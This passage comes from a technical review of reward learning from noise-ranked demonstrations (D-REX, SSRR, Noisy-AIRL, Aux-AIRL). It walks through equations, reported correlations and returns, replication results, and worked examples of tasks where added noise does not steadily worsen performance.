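Suppose the running robot covers 40 meters without noise, 39 meters at ε = 0.01 and 2 meters at ε = 1, and the learned reward is a weight w times the distance. The returns are then 40w, 39w and 2w. Whatever the weight, the middle return is 97% of the way from the lowest to the highest, so training cannot move it to the halfway point. A reward that penalizes the stumbles after random actions would not help much either, since a run at ε = 0.01 contains about 10 random actions and a run at ε = 1 contains 1,000.

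The rule that drops pairs of runs with similar noise levels also gives the loss some information about the spacing between noise levels. With the minimum gap of 0.3 that Brown and colleagues used for the robots, D-REX never compares a run at ε = 0 with one at ε = 0.01, so the loss has no term that separates them.

The three-level result therefore describes the solution that the loss favors, which the trained network may not reach. A flexible network can distort the returns more at intermediate noise levels, where the runs contain states that neither the clone nor the random policy visits often. Experiments are needed to determine how much this matters.

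### Ten measured curves

To measure the actual noise–performance curve, Chen and colleagues used PPO to train policies on the true reward in five Atari games and five MuJoCo robot tasks. They ran each policy at evenly spaced noise levels from 0 to 1, with 5 levels for the games and 20 for the robots, and recorded the true return over 20 runs. They repeated the measurement with two other reinforcement learning algorithms.

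The curves differed from task to task, but Chen and colleagues found that a *sigmoid* with four parameters described them well:

$$\sigma(\varepsilon) = \frac{c}{1+e^{-k(\varepsilon-x_0)}} + y_0$$

This is an S-shaped curve, where y₀ is the level of its lower end, c is its height, x₀ is the noise level at its midpoint, and k sets its steepness. When c is positive and k is negative, the curve falls as noise rises. This shape makes sense for a capable policy because a few random actions do little harm, more of them make performance collapse, and after that extra noise can't make it much worse.

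Chen and colleagues measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in returns that a curve accounts for. The sigmoid's R² averaged 0.996, with a standard deviation of 0.004. The relationship they attribute to D-REX averaged 0.812, with a standard deviation of 0.153, so it fit some tasks much worse than others.

This comparison favors the sigmoid because its four free parameters can be adjusted for each task, while the D-REX relationship has the same shape in every task. In the Atari games, Chen and colleagues also fit those parameters to averages at only five noise levels. Such a curve will pass close to almost any five points that fall smoothly, so the good fit there is weak evidence for the sigmoid. The robot tasks, with 20 noise levels, are a better test.

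The curves also come from policies trained for high performance on the true reward, whereas D-REX and SSRR add noise to policies learned from poor demonstrations. A policy that starts near the level of random behavior has less performance to lose, and its curve may have no flat section at the top. The measurements are good evidence that spacing matters for capable policies, but weaker evidence that a sigmoid is the right shape for the policies SSRR uses. A sigmoid also can't describe a curve that rises before it falls, so SSRR depends on the monotonicity assumption as much as D-REX does.

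### A reward model and a policy from AIRL

Outside a benchmark, a learner can't measure the true return at each noise level, so SSRR gets a first estimate of the noisy runs' returns from *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL), which learns a reward model and a policy at the same time.

Like GAIL, AIRL trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's actions from the policy's. Its classifier has a special form, so that a reward can be read off it:

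$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and f is a neural network. D is the estimated probability that the action came from the demonstrator. If the policy takes an action with probability 0.2 and e^f is 0.8, then D is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. Training raises f for the demonstrator's actions and lowers it for the policy's. The policy uses f as its reward, with a bonus for staying somewhat random. As f and the policy train against each other, the policy comes to behave like the demonstrator.

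SSRR then adds noise to the AIRL policy just as D-REX adds noise to the clone. *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021), a follow-up to SSRR, reports 21 noise levels, evenly spaced from 0 to 1. For every run, SSRR stores the noise level, the states and actions, and the reward f gives each step. The sum of these rewards is the run's estimated return.

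This stage takes more computation with AIRL than with cloning, because AIRL has to run its policy in the simulator throughout training, while a clone learns from the recordings alone.

The estimated return also measures imitation. AIRL rewards whatever resembles the demonstrations, so a run in which the robot drags its left leg like the demonstrator scores well. SSRR therefore measures how fast noise destroys this resemblance, and that rate tracks performance only if the demonstrator's behavior is mostly useful.

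### From estimated returns to reward targets

The next step is to fit the sigmoid to the estimated returns by least squares, choosing the four parameters that minimize the sum of squared differences between the curve and the estimates. Suppose the result is c = 1,000, k = −10, x₀ = 0.3 and y₀ = 0. The curve then gives the targets in the third column below. For comparison, the last column shows where the ranking loss would pull the return of a single run between ε = 0 and 1 if the returns at those two noise levels were held fixed.

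| Noise level ε | e^(10(ε − 0.3)) | Target return σ(ε) | Middle return under the ranking loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 953 | (fixed) |
| 0.1 | 0.135 | 881 | 477 |
| 0.5 | 7.389 | 119 | 477 |
| 1 | 1,097 | 1 | (fixed) |

Raising the noise level ε from 0 to 0.1 lowers the policy's score by 72 points, and raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the score by another 762. The ranking loss would make the predicted score far too low for the run at ε = 0.1 and far too high for the run at ε = 0.5.

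Fitting a curve also smooths out errors in AIRL's estimates. If AIRL estimated returns of 860 at ε = 0.1 and 890 at ε = 0.15, they would be in the wrong order, but the curve gives 881 and 818. Chen and colleagues compare the sigmoid to a *low-pass filter*, which removes rapid fluctuations from a signal and keeps the slow trend.

The last step before reinforcement learning trains a new reward network R_θ on the noisy runs. Its learned return for each run should match the curve at that run's noise level:

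$$L_{SSRR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\left(\sum_{t} R_\theta(s_t,a_t) - \sigma(\varepsilon_\tau)\right)^2\right]$$

Here ε_τ is the noise level of run τ. The target doesn't depend on how well the run went, so a lucky run at ε = 0.5 that AIRL scored at 600 gets a target of 119, the same as a run at that noise level that failed at once. AIRL's reward model therefore affects the final reward only through the four parameters of the curve.

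As in D-REX, the network trains on snippets, so the target has to shrink with the snippet's length. A 50-step snippet from a 1,000-step run gets a twentieth of the run's target. The snippet's target is therefore 44 at ε = 0.1 and about 6 at ε = 0.5, or 0.88 and 0.12 per step.

This division assumes that return accumulates evenly over a run. If the robot runs well for 800 steps and then falls, the snippets before and after the fall get the same target. The network can still learn different rewards for running and lying down, because each kind of state appears in many runs. Suppose three quarters of the snippets of upright running come from runs at ε = 0.1 and the rest from runs at ε = 0.5. Minimizing the squared error then gives a step of upright running a reward near the average, 0.75 × 0.88 + 0.25 × 0.12 = 0.69. If snippets of the robot on the ground come only from runs at ε = 0.5, a step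 on the ground gets 0.12.

The targets set the scale and zero point of the learned reward, which the ranking loss leaves undetermined, though in AIRL's units rather than the true reward's. The other weakness of noise rankings remains, because dragging the left leg also fades as noise increases and so would still earn a high reward under SSRR.

### Noise during AIRL training

AIRL trains its reward model on the demonstrations and the current policy's runs. By the end of training these look alike, and the model has been trained on few of the stumbles and falls of a policy that acts mostly at random. SSRR uses the reward model to score such runs. Chen and colleagues therefore developed *Noisy-AIRL*, which adds noise to the policy during AIRL training so that the reward model is also trained on the states that noise leads to.

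On its own, this would train the classifier against the wrong policy. Its task is to tell the demonstrator from the policy π, but the data would come from the noisy policy π_ε. Noisy-AIRL corrects for this with *importance weights*, which count each sampled action in proportion to how much more likely it is under π than under π_ε:

$$L_D = -\mathbb{E}_{demo}\left[\log D(s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\varepsilon}\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_\varepsilon(a\mid s)}\log(1-D(s,a))\right]$$

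For example, suppose there are four actions, the policy picks one with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1, and the noise level is 0.4.

| Action | Probability under π | Probability under π_ε | Weight | Weight × probability under π_ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorite | 0.7 | 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.52 | 1.35 | 0.7 |
| Each other action | 0.1 | 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.16 | 0.625 | 0.1 |

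The last column matches the first, so within any one state, the weighted data look as if π had chosen the actions.

Noisy-AIRL weights each step by the ratio for that step alone, so the weights do not correct for how the policy reached the state. A full correction would also multiply in the ratios for all the earlier steps of the run, which would mostly cancel the effect of the noise. A random torque that π would almost never choose gets a weight close to zero, but the stumble it causes still counts in full if π's own action comes next. Chen and colleagues wanted this because the reward model has to score states that the policy would rarely reach without noise.

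### How closely the learned rewards match the true ones

Chen and colleagues compared SSRR with D-REX on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant. They turned off early termination on Hopper and Ant because it makes run length a proxy for skill. To separate the effects of the noisy runs and the loss, they trained both methods on runs from three sources: a cloned policy (as in the original D-REX), an AIRL policy and a Noisy-AIRL policy. The table gives the average reward correlation over five trials.

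| Robot | Source of the noisy runs | SSRR | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Clone | 0.883 | 0.845 |
| | AIRL | 0.917 | 0.895 |
| | Noisy-AIRL | 0.941 | 0.860 |
| Hopper | Clone | −0.050 | −0.023 |
| | AIRL | 0.813 | 0.797 |
| | Noisy-AIRL | 0.940 | 0.880 |
| Ant | Clone | 0.649 | 0.621 |
| | AIRL | 0.615 | 0.335 |
| | Noisy-AIRL | 0.970 | 0.199 |

The full SSRR method, using runs from Noisy-AIRL, reaches at least 0.94 on every robot. The original D-REX, using runs from a cloned policy, reaches 0.845 on HalfCheetah, 0.621 on Ant and nothing on Hopper.

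On Hopper, the source of the runs matters far more than the loss. Both methods have a correlation of about zero with runs from the clone and above 0.79 with runs from either kind of AIRL. SSRR does badly with the clone's runs even though it fits a curve, which suggests that the clone is the problem. The clone may have fallen early in most of its runs. Without early termination, the episode continues with the robot on the ground, which the demonstrations probably don't cover, and adding noise can then hardly make performance worse. This would also explain why Hopper was less of a problem for Brown and colleagues, whose clone scored 944 when episodes could end early.

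Ant is the only robot where the choice of loss makes a large difference, and only with runs from the two AIRL policies. With Noisy-AIRL runs, SSRR has a correlation of 0.970 and D-REX 0.199. On Ant, D-REX does best with runs from the clone. Chen and colleagues suggest that adding noise to a clone may produce runs that suit the ranking loss better, but they did not test this.

D-REX and SSRR are never more than 0.04 apart when both use runs from a clone. If the spacing of noise levels were the main weakness of D-REX, SSRR should have gained more there. Much of the gap between the complete methods comes from SSRR replacing the clone with a policy trained by Noisy-AIRL, which D-REX could also do. With Noisy-AIRL runs, D-REX reaches 0.86 on HalfCheetah and 0.88 on Hopper.

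Correlation also suits SSRR as a measure, because it is highest when learned returns rise linearly with true returns, so it penalizes wrong spacing even if the order is perfect. But Chen and colleagues also checked how often each learned reward put two trajectories in the right order, and SSRR did better there too, with 87.5% against 79.4% on HalfCheetah, 85.4% against 80.2% on Hopper and 88.0% against 68.1% on Ant.

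The 80.2% for D-REX on Hopper is hard to reconcile with a correlation near zero, since a reward unrelated to the true one would order about half of the pairs correctly. The figure probably comes from a different set of runs. The abstract has a similar inconsistency, which makes D-REX look better than it does in the table. Chen and colleagues report there that the reward correlation is about 0.95 for SSRR and about 0.75 for prior work. The table's three results for SSRR with Noisy-AIRL do average 0.95, but those for D-REX with a clone average 0.48. That average rises to 0.75 if Hopper's −0.023 is replaced by 0.797, the result for D-REX with AIRL runs.

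### Policies trained on the learned rewards

Chen and colleagues then trained new policies with *soft actor-critic*, a reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards a policy for keeping some randomness. These are the average true returns.

| Robot | Demonstrations | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | SSRR | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 1,085 | 1,085 | 2,853 | 1,619 |
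| Hopper | 4 | 1,130 | 1,253 | 3,298 | 1,574 |
| Ant | 10 | 1,157 | 1,202 | 3,944 | 2,185 |

SSRR scored about three times as high as the average demonstration and beat D-REX by 76% on HalfCheetah, 110% on Hopper and 81% on Ant. D-REX also beat the best demonstration on all three robots, so its gains don't depend on early termination, though they are smaller than SSRR's. The Hopper result again suggests that the learned reward was better than the average correlation with a clone would indicate.

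One reason may be how Chen and colleagues selected the rewards. They learned five reward models per method and trained a policy on the one that correlated best with the true reward. This helped both methods, so it doesn't obviously favor SSRR, but it means both methods' scores were obtained with help from the true reward. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2021) object in *Aux-AIRL* that nobody can select rewards this way in a real task, where the true reward is unknown.

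When Cui and colleagues repeated the SSRR pipeline, the results varied widely. They trained AIRL once, generated one set of noisy runs, and then carried out the remaining steps three times on each of two robots. On HalfCheetah:

| Repetition | Reward correlation | True return of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.971 | 1,727 |
| 2 | 0.955 | 2,419 |
| 3 | 0.969 | −699 |

The policy with the best return came from the reward with the lowest correlation, and a reward with a correlation of 0.969 produced a robot that ran backwards or wasted its energy. So a high correlation does not guarantee a good policy, because it is measured only on the trajectories in the test set, and optimizing the reward can lead the policy away from them.

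SSRR averaged 1,149 over the three repetitions, just above the demonstrator's 1,085 and far below the 2,853 that Chen and colleagues reported. On Hopper it averaged 1,917, compared with 3,298 in the original. Three repetitions are too few for a precise estimate, and Cui and colleagues built on a single AIRL run, which may have been poor. But the original scores are best read as what SSRR achieves when things go well.

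### A table-tennis robot

Chen and colleagues also tried SSRR on a physical Sawyer robot arm, which had to learn a topspin strike in table tennis. Topspin makes the ball drop sharply after it crosses the net. A person guided the arm by hand through five deliberately mediocre strikes, which were slow, had little spin and only just cleared the net.

The researchers filmed the ball and measured each return's speed toward the other side and its downward acceleration, which increases with topspin. They compared the five demonstrations with five strikes by a policy trained with AIRL and ten by the SSRR policy. Standard deviations are in parentheses.

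| Measure | Demonstrations | AIRL | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (pixels per second) | 122.8 (36.7) | 107.1 (1.7) | 162.0 (31.2) |
| Downward acceleration (pixels per second²) | 319.0 (6.6) | 331.0 (27.4) | 363.6 (29.4) |
| Reward learned by SSRR | 61.8 (4.2) | 73.7 (2.3) | 86.3 (13.5) |

The SSRR policy returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrations, and the differences in speed and acceleration were significant at the 5% level. This is the only SSRR result that doesn't come from a simulator, and the demonstrations came from a person rather than a partially trained policy.

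However, the SSRR average covers ten successful strikes and leaves out any misses. A robot that hits the ball harder may also miss the table more often, so the measured gains do not show that the robot became a better player overall.

The abstract also claims 40% more topspin, but the downward acceleration rose by only 14%. The 40% may come from the learned reward, which rose by that amount. The 14% probably understates the increase in spin, because part of the acceleration is due to gravity, which is the same in every strike. If gravity made up 200 of the 319 pixels per second², the rest would have risen from 119 to 164, or by 37%. The table does not separate gravity from spin. The rise in learned reward isn't independent evidence of improvement, because the policy was trained to maximize that reward.

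### Does the shape of the curve matter?

Cui and colleagues also tested which parts of SSRR are necessary. They first removed the sigmoid and trained the reward network to match AIRL's estimated returns directly. On Hopper, the resulting policies scored between 1,007 and 1,024, below the average demonstration of 1,130. On HalfCheetah, they scored between −334 and −248, worse than the AIRL policy itself. Making the target depend on the noise level therefore helps. Cui and colleagues suspect that AIRL's reward is too unreliable in unfamiliar states to serve as a target.

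Next they replaced the sigmoid with a straight line, a quadratic or an exponential curve, each fitted to AIRL's estimates. The table gives the average of three repetitions, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Fitted curve | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1,149 (945) | 1,917 (102) |
| Straight line | 821 (209) | 2,447 (199) |
| Quadratic | 775 (419) | 1,630 (340) |
| Exponential | 476 (881) | 2,529 (315) |

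On HalfCheetah, the sigmoid has the highest average and is the only one of the four curves that beats the demonstration, but the standard errors are too large to tell the four apart. On Hopper, all four beat the demonstration, and the line and the exponential do better than the sigmoid. Cui and colleagues conclude that the curve's shape isn't critical.

They then picked four curves by hand instead of fitting them, all falling from 1 at ε = 0 to about 0 at ε = 1. On HalfCheetah, the only robot they report for this test, each outperformed its fitted counterpart on average.

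| Hand-picked curve | Target at ε = 0.5 | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 2 − 2/(1 + e^(−5ε)) | 0.15 | 3,376 (638) |
| Straight line, 1 − ε | 0.50 | 4,947 (515) |
| Quadratic, (1 − ε)² | 0.25 | 2,521 (798) |
| Exponential, e^(−5ε) | 0.08 | 2,046 (1,229) |

The straight line scored highest, and it is close to what D-REX's ranking implies when the noise levels are evenly spaced. This result complicates the objection that motivated SSRR. Although the measured curves are not straight, on this robot a made-up straight line gave better policies than a curve fitted to performance estimates.

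The fitted curves may have failed because of their scale rather than their shape. The hand-picked targets run from 0 to 1, while the fitted ones are in whatever units AIRL's reward has, and soft actor-critic is sensitive to the scale of the reward because it weighs the reward against a bonus for randomness. Comparing both kinds of curve over the same range would settle this.

Cui and colleagues instead argue that SSRR and D-REX both work because they force the learned reward to rank less noisy behavior higher, and that a steep drop when noise appears is what matters. Their results support the claim about ranking more strongly than the claim about steepness. The exponential curve drops most steeply at low noise and the straight line least steeply, but the line had the highest average return. One of the exponential curve's three policies failed with a return of −397, while the other two scored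 above 3,000, so the order of the averages may be due to chance.

### One training step in place of four

SSRR trains AIRL, fits a curve, trains a reward network and then runs reinforcement learning. If the shape of the curve doesn't matter, some of these steps may be unnecessary. Cui and colleagues therefore built the noise comparison into AIRL itself, in a method they call *Aux-AIRL*. It adds a second, "auxiliary" loss to the training of AIRL's reward model:

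$$L_{aux} = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \ge \varepsilon_0}\left[V(\pi_\varepsilon)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon < \varepsilon_0}\left[V(\pi_\varepsilon)\right]$$

V(π_ε) is the expected learned return of the policy at noise level ε, and ε₀ is a fixed noise threshold. If policies with noise above ε₀ have an average learned return of 300 and those below it average 500, the loss is 300 − 500 = −200. Training lowers the loss by widening this gap, so the reward model learns to score noisy behavior lower while it is still learning to recognize the demonstrator's behavior.

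Estimating these returns separately would be slow. Cui and colleagues use the fact that the difference in return between two policies equals the sum of the advantages of the actions in one policy's runs, where an action's *advantage* is how much better it is than the other policy's usual behavior. In AIRL's theory, the network f estimates this advantage, so the extra loss can use AIRL's own network and needs no separate curve or reward network.

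| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1,085 | 1,130 |
| AIRL | 1,873 | 1,189 |
| Aux-AIRL | 2,192 | 1,454 |

Aux-AIRL beat plain AIRL by 17% on HalfCheetah and 22% on Hopper. On HalfCheetah it also scored higher than Cui and colleagues' own runs of SSRR with a fitted sigmoid, which averaged 1,149, but on Hopper it scored below their 1,917. More demonstrations did not help on Hopper, where Aux-AIRL scored 1,668 with one demonstration and 1,454 with four.

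Plain AIRL scored 73% above the demonstrator on HalfCheetah, although it is an imitation method. It also did better than the policies trained with any of the fitted curves, so in these runs the later steps of SSRR made an already good policy worse on average. Part of SSRR's advantage over D-REX on this robot may therefore come from starting with AIRL.

Aux-AIRL uses even less information than D-REX, because it sorts the noise levels into two groups and ignores their spacing and the order within each group. Cui and colleagues list this as a limitation and would like a method that uses the amount of noise, as SSRR does. They also point out that the two losses conflict, since AIRL rewards behavior for resembling the demonstrations while the auxiliary loss is meant to help the policy surpass them. Both of their robots have the same simple objective, to move forward faster, which they consider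 easy to extrapolate. Getting the curve right might matter more in a task where the policy has to do something qualitatively different from the demonstrator.

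## Tasks where more noise does not mean worse behavior

D-REX, SSRR and Aux-AIRL all depend on the *monotonicity assumption*, that a policy's expected return only falls as noise increases. Brown and colleagues tested this on all nine of their tasks by plotting the clones' true return at each noise level. With little noise, the clones tended to do about as well as the average demonstration. As noise increased, their returns fell to those of a random policy, and Brown and colleagues call this fall "near-monotonic". But each point for the robots averages only five runs, and the Atari plots have points at only five noise levels, none of them at zero or between 0.02 and 0.25, so the plots would not show a rise in that range.

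The assumption can fail in several ways, and some are better documented than others.

| Shape of the curve | Cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rises, then falls | A clone without randomness freezes | Reported for most Atari games |
| Flat at low noise | The task tolerates small errors | Measured on simulated robots, with milder noise than D-REX uses |
| Flat at low noise | Most of the noise falls in idle moments, or a heavy machine averages it out | Argued |
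| Flat at high noise | Every run of an all-or-nothing task fails | Argued |
| Rises throughout | The clone does worse than random actions | Argued |
| Falls, but ends at random behavior | Some behavior is worse than random | Argued, though one simulated robot did learn to move backward |

### Clones that freeze

A clone without randomness always takes the same action in the same state. If that action leaves the state unchanged, the clone repeats it forever, as with the Breakout clone that never releases a new ball. Brown and colleagues found that this happens often in Atari games, so most games needed some noise even at the lowest noise level.

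The demonstrators did not get stuck in this way, probably because they were partially trained policies that sampled their actions. If a demonstrator presses the release button 10% of the time while it waits, and otherwise moves the paddle or does nothing, it waits ten steps on average. The clone always takes the most probable action, so it never presses the button. Choosing actions this way removes a demonstrator's occasional mistakes, but here it also removes the occasional button press that restarts the game.

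Any amount of noise eventually frees a stuck clone. With four actions and ε = 0.02, the clone randomly presses the right button once every 200 steps on average, and at ε = 0.25 once every 16. This is why the lowest noise level for Atari was 0.02, although an appendix to the D-REX paper gives 0.01, which would double the average wait to 400 steps.

Freezing seems to be less of a problem for other policies. Chen and colleagues also measured fully trained Atari policies at ε = 0, and a falling sigmoid still fit the policies' curves closely. In *Critic Regularized Regression*, Wang, Novikov and colleagues (2020) trained policies for simulated robots by imitating the recorded actions that were good according to a learned estimate of future reward. These policies draw their actions from a probability distribution, and removing this randomness rarely made them worse.

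A cloned policy for a robot arm might freeze if the person demonstrating the task pauses before each grasp, because the recording then contains many nearly identical states in which the right action is to stay still. This is only an argument by analogy with Breakout.

### A worked example

Suppose a clone freezes at the start of a task with four actions, only one of which frees it. It has 50 steps to escape and must then take ten correct actions in a row. Once free, the clone always takes the correct action unless noise changes its choice.

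At each step, noise picks the freeing action with probability ε/4, so the clone escapes in time with probability 1 − (1 − ε/4)^50. Each of the ten later actions is wrong with probability 3ε/4. The probability of success is therefore

$$P(\text{success}) = \left[1-\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\right)^{50}\right]\left(1-\frac{3\varepsilon}{4}\right)^{10}$$

| Noise level ε | Escapes in time | Takes ten correct actions | Succeeds | Average steps spent frozen |
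|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.19 | 44 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 29 |
| 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 8 |

The success rate rises until ε is about 0.075 and then falls. The noise ranking gets five of the ten pairs of noise levels wrong. It puts ε = 0, which never succeeds, above each of the other four levels, and ε = 0.02 above ε = 0.1.

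For the robots, D-REX drops pairs whose noise levels differ by less than 0.3. Doing the same here leaves three pairs. All three compare ε = 0.5 with a lower level, and the pair with ε = 0 is ranked wrongly. The filter lowers the share of wrong pairs from a half to a third, but it also discards three of the five correct pairs.

A more serious problem is that the time spent frozen, shown in the last column, falls steadily as noise rises. D-REX learns to reward whatever decreases with noise, so even the correctly ordered pairs train the reward network to give higher reward to standing still at the start.

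The Atari noise schedule, which starts at 0.02 and then goes to 0.25, would put all its levels in the right order here because it skips the peak. But runs at 0.02 still spend 44 steps frozen, compared with 15 at 0.25, so the learned reward would still be higher for freezing. This may partly explain why some policies trained with D-REX sat at the start screen.

### Why a sigmoid cannot follow this curve

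SSRR replaces the ranking with a fitted curve, but a sigmoid can't rise and then fall. Its slope is

$$\sigma'(\varepsilon) = \frac{c\,k\,e^{-k(\varepsilon-x_0)}}{\left(1+e^{-k(\varepsilon-x_0)}\right)^2}$$

Everything in this fraction except c and k is positive, so the slope has the same sign as c × k at every noise level.

In the worked example, the success rates at the first five of SSRR's 21 noise levels are 0, 0.32, 0.33, 0.26 and 0.18, and the rest fall toward zero. The best-fitting curve that never rises is flat at about 0.23 from noise level 0 to 0.15. It explains 70% of the variation in success rates, and a falling sigmoid can explain no more. The frozen runs, which always fail, would then share the highest target, so the reward network would learn to give them high scores.

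A poor fit could be a warning, since sigmoids fitted to true returns explained nearly all of the variation. But SSRR fits its curve to AIRL's estimates, and the fit can look excellent even if those estimates are wrong.

Suppose the demonstrator often waits in the pose where the policy freezes. AIRL's reward model might then give 1 per step for the policy's usual actions, including waiting, and 0.2 for any other action. The estimated reward per step would then fall linearly from 1 at ε = 0 to 0.4 at ε = 1. A wide sigmoid fits a straight line almost perfectly, so the fit would not reveal that the true success rate at ε = 0 is zero. SSRR's later steps rely on the fitted curve and would not correct the error.

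Noisy-AIRL should make the estimates more accurate at high noise, but a waiting pose that appears in the demonstrations could still earn a high reward.

Crowley and colleagues object to the fitted curve more generally. They argue that choosing its form in advance may bias the estimated range of returns, which is one reason they built SPLASH on D-REX.

### Flat at low noise

In the tests by Wang and colleagues, switching off a policy's randomness usually helped in tasks with few or moderately many motors, but often only slightly. Where the gain was small, a little noise barely hurts performance, so which of two low-noise runs scores higher depends mostly on chance. The effect was much larger for simulated humanoids, whose episodes end when they fall. These policies' own randomness keeps actions near the preferred one, while D-REX draws torques from the whole range, so these results are evidence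 only about the low-noise end of the performance curve.

Timing can also make noise harmless. In their follow-up to SSRR, Chen and colleagues give the example of a robot that is idle for the first two seconds of a demonstration. Noise during those seconds has little effect, but the same noise can ruin a maneuver.

Suppose only 20 of a robot's 1,000 steps matter, and one random action in any of them makes the run fail. A run at noise level ε then succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^20, which is 36% at ε = 0.05, 12% at ε = 0.1 and 1% at ε = 0.2. A run at ε = 0.05 contains about 50 random actions, but in more than a third of such runs none of them falls on the 20 steps that matter.

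A heavy machine may barely respond to noise because random actions in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a boat turns according to the average of the last 100 rudder commands, which range from −1 to 1, and the clone's command is 0.4. At ε = 0.2, the average command is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, give or take 0.03. If the clone steers harder when the boat turns too slowly, it can raise its command to 0.5, which brings the average back to 0.4, and the boat sails as it did without noise. As noise increases, the clone eventually can't compensate, so the curve stays flat and then drops.

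Chen and colleagues used a different kind of noise on their table-tennis robot, which takes speed commands. They added smooth, randomly generated bumps to the speed of each joint, from none at the lowest noise level to eight at the highest, and report that performance was clearly worse at the highest level than at the lowest. A smooth bump lasts many steps, so it doesn't cancel out the way independent random commands do. This is one of the few noise–performance curves observed on a physical robot, although the paper gives no scores for the individual levels.

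### Flat at high noise

In the example with 20 critical steps, almost all of the drop in performance happens below ε = 0.2. The D-REX robot experiments use 20 noise levels, and 16 of them are at 0.2 or above, where at most 1% of runs in the example succeed. Of the 105 pairs of levels that pass the 0.3 filter, 55 compare two of these 16 levels. In a task like the example, more than half of the training pairs would therefore come from runs that almost always end in the same failure, but D-REX would still label one run in each pair as better.

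The network can only fit such labels by finding some other difference between the runs, such as how jerkily the robot moves. This might still help, because an arm at ε = 0.3 may get closer to the object before it fails than one at ε = 0.9, and the network would then learn to reward progress that the score doesn't record. But the label is the same whether the less noisy arm got closer or only moved more smoothly.

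Knowing the scores doesn't solve this problem. Crowley and colleagues discard pairs whose scores contradict the noise ranking, but they keep pairs with equal scores. In the worked example with the frozen clone, 73% of pairs with one run at ε = 0.02 and one at ε = 0.25 have the same outcome, usually because both runs fail. Another 17% agree with the noise ranking, and the filter would remove only the 10% that contradict it.

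The curve is also flat for a clone that already scores near the minimum, like the capture-the-flag clone that learned steering commands. Its average score was −1.86. The demonstration games allowed each team at most two captures. If the test games did too, the lowest possible score was −2, so noise could have lowered the clone's score by at most 0.14. For the noisy runs of the stronger clone, Crowley and colleagues raised the limit to ten captures, which left much more room for the score to fall.

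### Curves that rise throughout

If the clone picks the best action less often than chance, noise can make it better. Noise can also help when doing nothing is the safest choice. Suppose a robot can either lift a full pan or leave it alone. The reward is 1 for lifting the pan cleanly, -2 for spilling it, and 0 for leaving it alone. The demonstrator always lifts the pan, and the clone copies this but spills 60% of the time.

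Without noise, the clone's average return is 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.8. Noise makes the robot leave the pan alone with probability ε/2, which raises the average return to −0.6 at ε = 0.5 and −0.4 at ε = 1. The noise ranking is wrong for every pair of noise levels, and the learned reward would favor lifting the pan.

More runs would not help, and adding do-nothing runs, as Brown and colleagues did for Atari, would make the ranking worse because it would put leaving the pan alone last.

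D-REX assumes that the demonstrations are better than random behavior, but a clone of good demonstrations may still be no better than random. The HalfCheetah clone, which scored −116, may have come close to this. The benchmark's reward for this robot is its forward speed minus 0.1 times the sum of its squared torques, so uniformly random torques lose about 200 points over 1,000 steps even if the robot stays where it is. The clone was probably only about 100 points better than that. The small drop in reward from adding noise was enough for D-REX, but a slightly worse clone might have had no drop at all.

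### Behavior worse than random

As noise increases, a policy approaches random behavior, but some behavior is worse than random. In their follow-up to SSRR, Chen and colleagues give the example of a simulated cheetah that should run forward. Random torques leave it more or less in place, while running backward earns a lower reward. D-REX and SSRR will hardly ever generate runs where the cheetah goes backward, however much noise they add.

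Suppose the clone runs forward at 2 meters per second, the clone with half its actions random at 1, and the random policy at 0. A reward equal to forward speed fits the noise ranking, but so does a reward equal to speed in either direction, which scores running backward as highly as running forward. Reinforcement learning starts from a policy that moves roughly at random, so it could increase the second reward by going either way. Adding one backward run at the bottom of the ranking would rule that reward out.

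There is some evidence that this can happen. When Cui and colleagues repeated SSRR, one HalfCheetah policy had a true return of −699. The torque penalty is at most 0.6 per step, or 600 over a run, so the robot must have moved backward on average. The missing backward runs are a plausible cause, but nobody tested whether adding them would have prevented it.

People's mistakes also tend to follow patterns that random actions don't reproduce. A driver who always brakes late behaves differently from one who presses the pedals at random. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) study recordings from several demonstrators of unknown skill, and compare methods partly by whether those methods can handle mistakes that are not random. One earlier method they discuss models unskilled behavior as uniformly random actions, which is also how D-REX produces its worst runs. Their own method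 assumes no particular kind of bad behavior, but it does assume that all demonstrators share the same good policy and the same bad one, and differ only in how much of each their recordings contain.

### Checking the curve with a few judgments

A program can detect some failures without human judgment. It can run the clone at ε = 0 and look for long stretches in which the state doesn't change, which would reveal a frozen clone. If the task has a clear success condition, the program can also plot the success rate at each noise level.

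Otherwise, a person can watch a few runs at each noise level. In the worked example, with ten runs at each of five levels, the viewer would judge 50 runs as successes or failures. All ten runs at ε = 0 would fail, and there is a 98% chance that at least one of the ten at ε = 0.1 would succeed. The viewer would also see that the robot never moves at ε = 0, which is stronger evidence than the count.

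If performance changes gradually with noise, ranking two noise levels correctly takes more runs. For example, if two levels' average returns differ by 200 and the standard deviation across runs is 300, comparing one run from each level gives the wrong order 32% of the time. Averaging over more runs lowers that chance.

| Runs per level | Probability that the averages are in the wrong order |
|---|---|
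| 1 | 32% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 10 | 7% |
| 20 | 2% |

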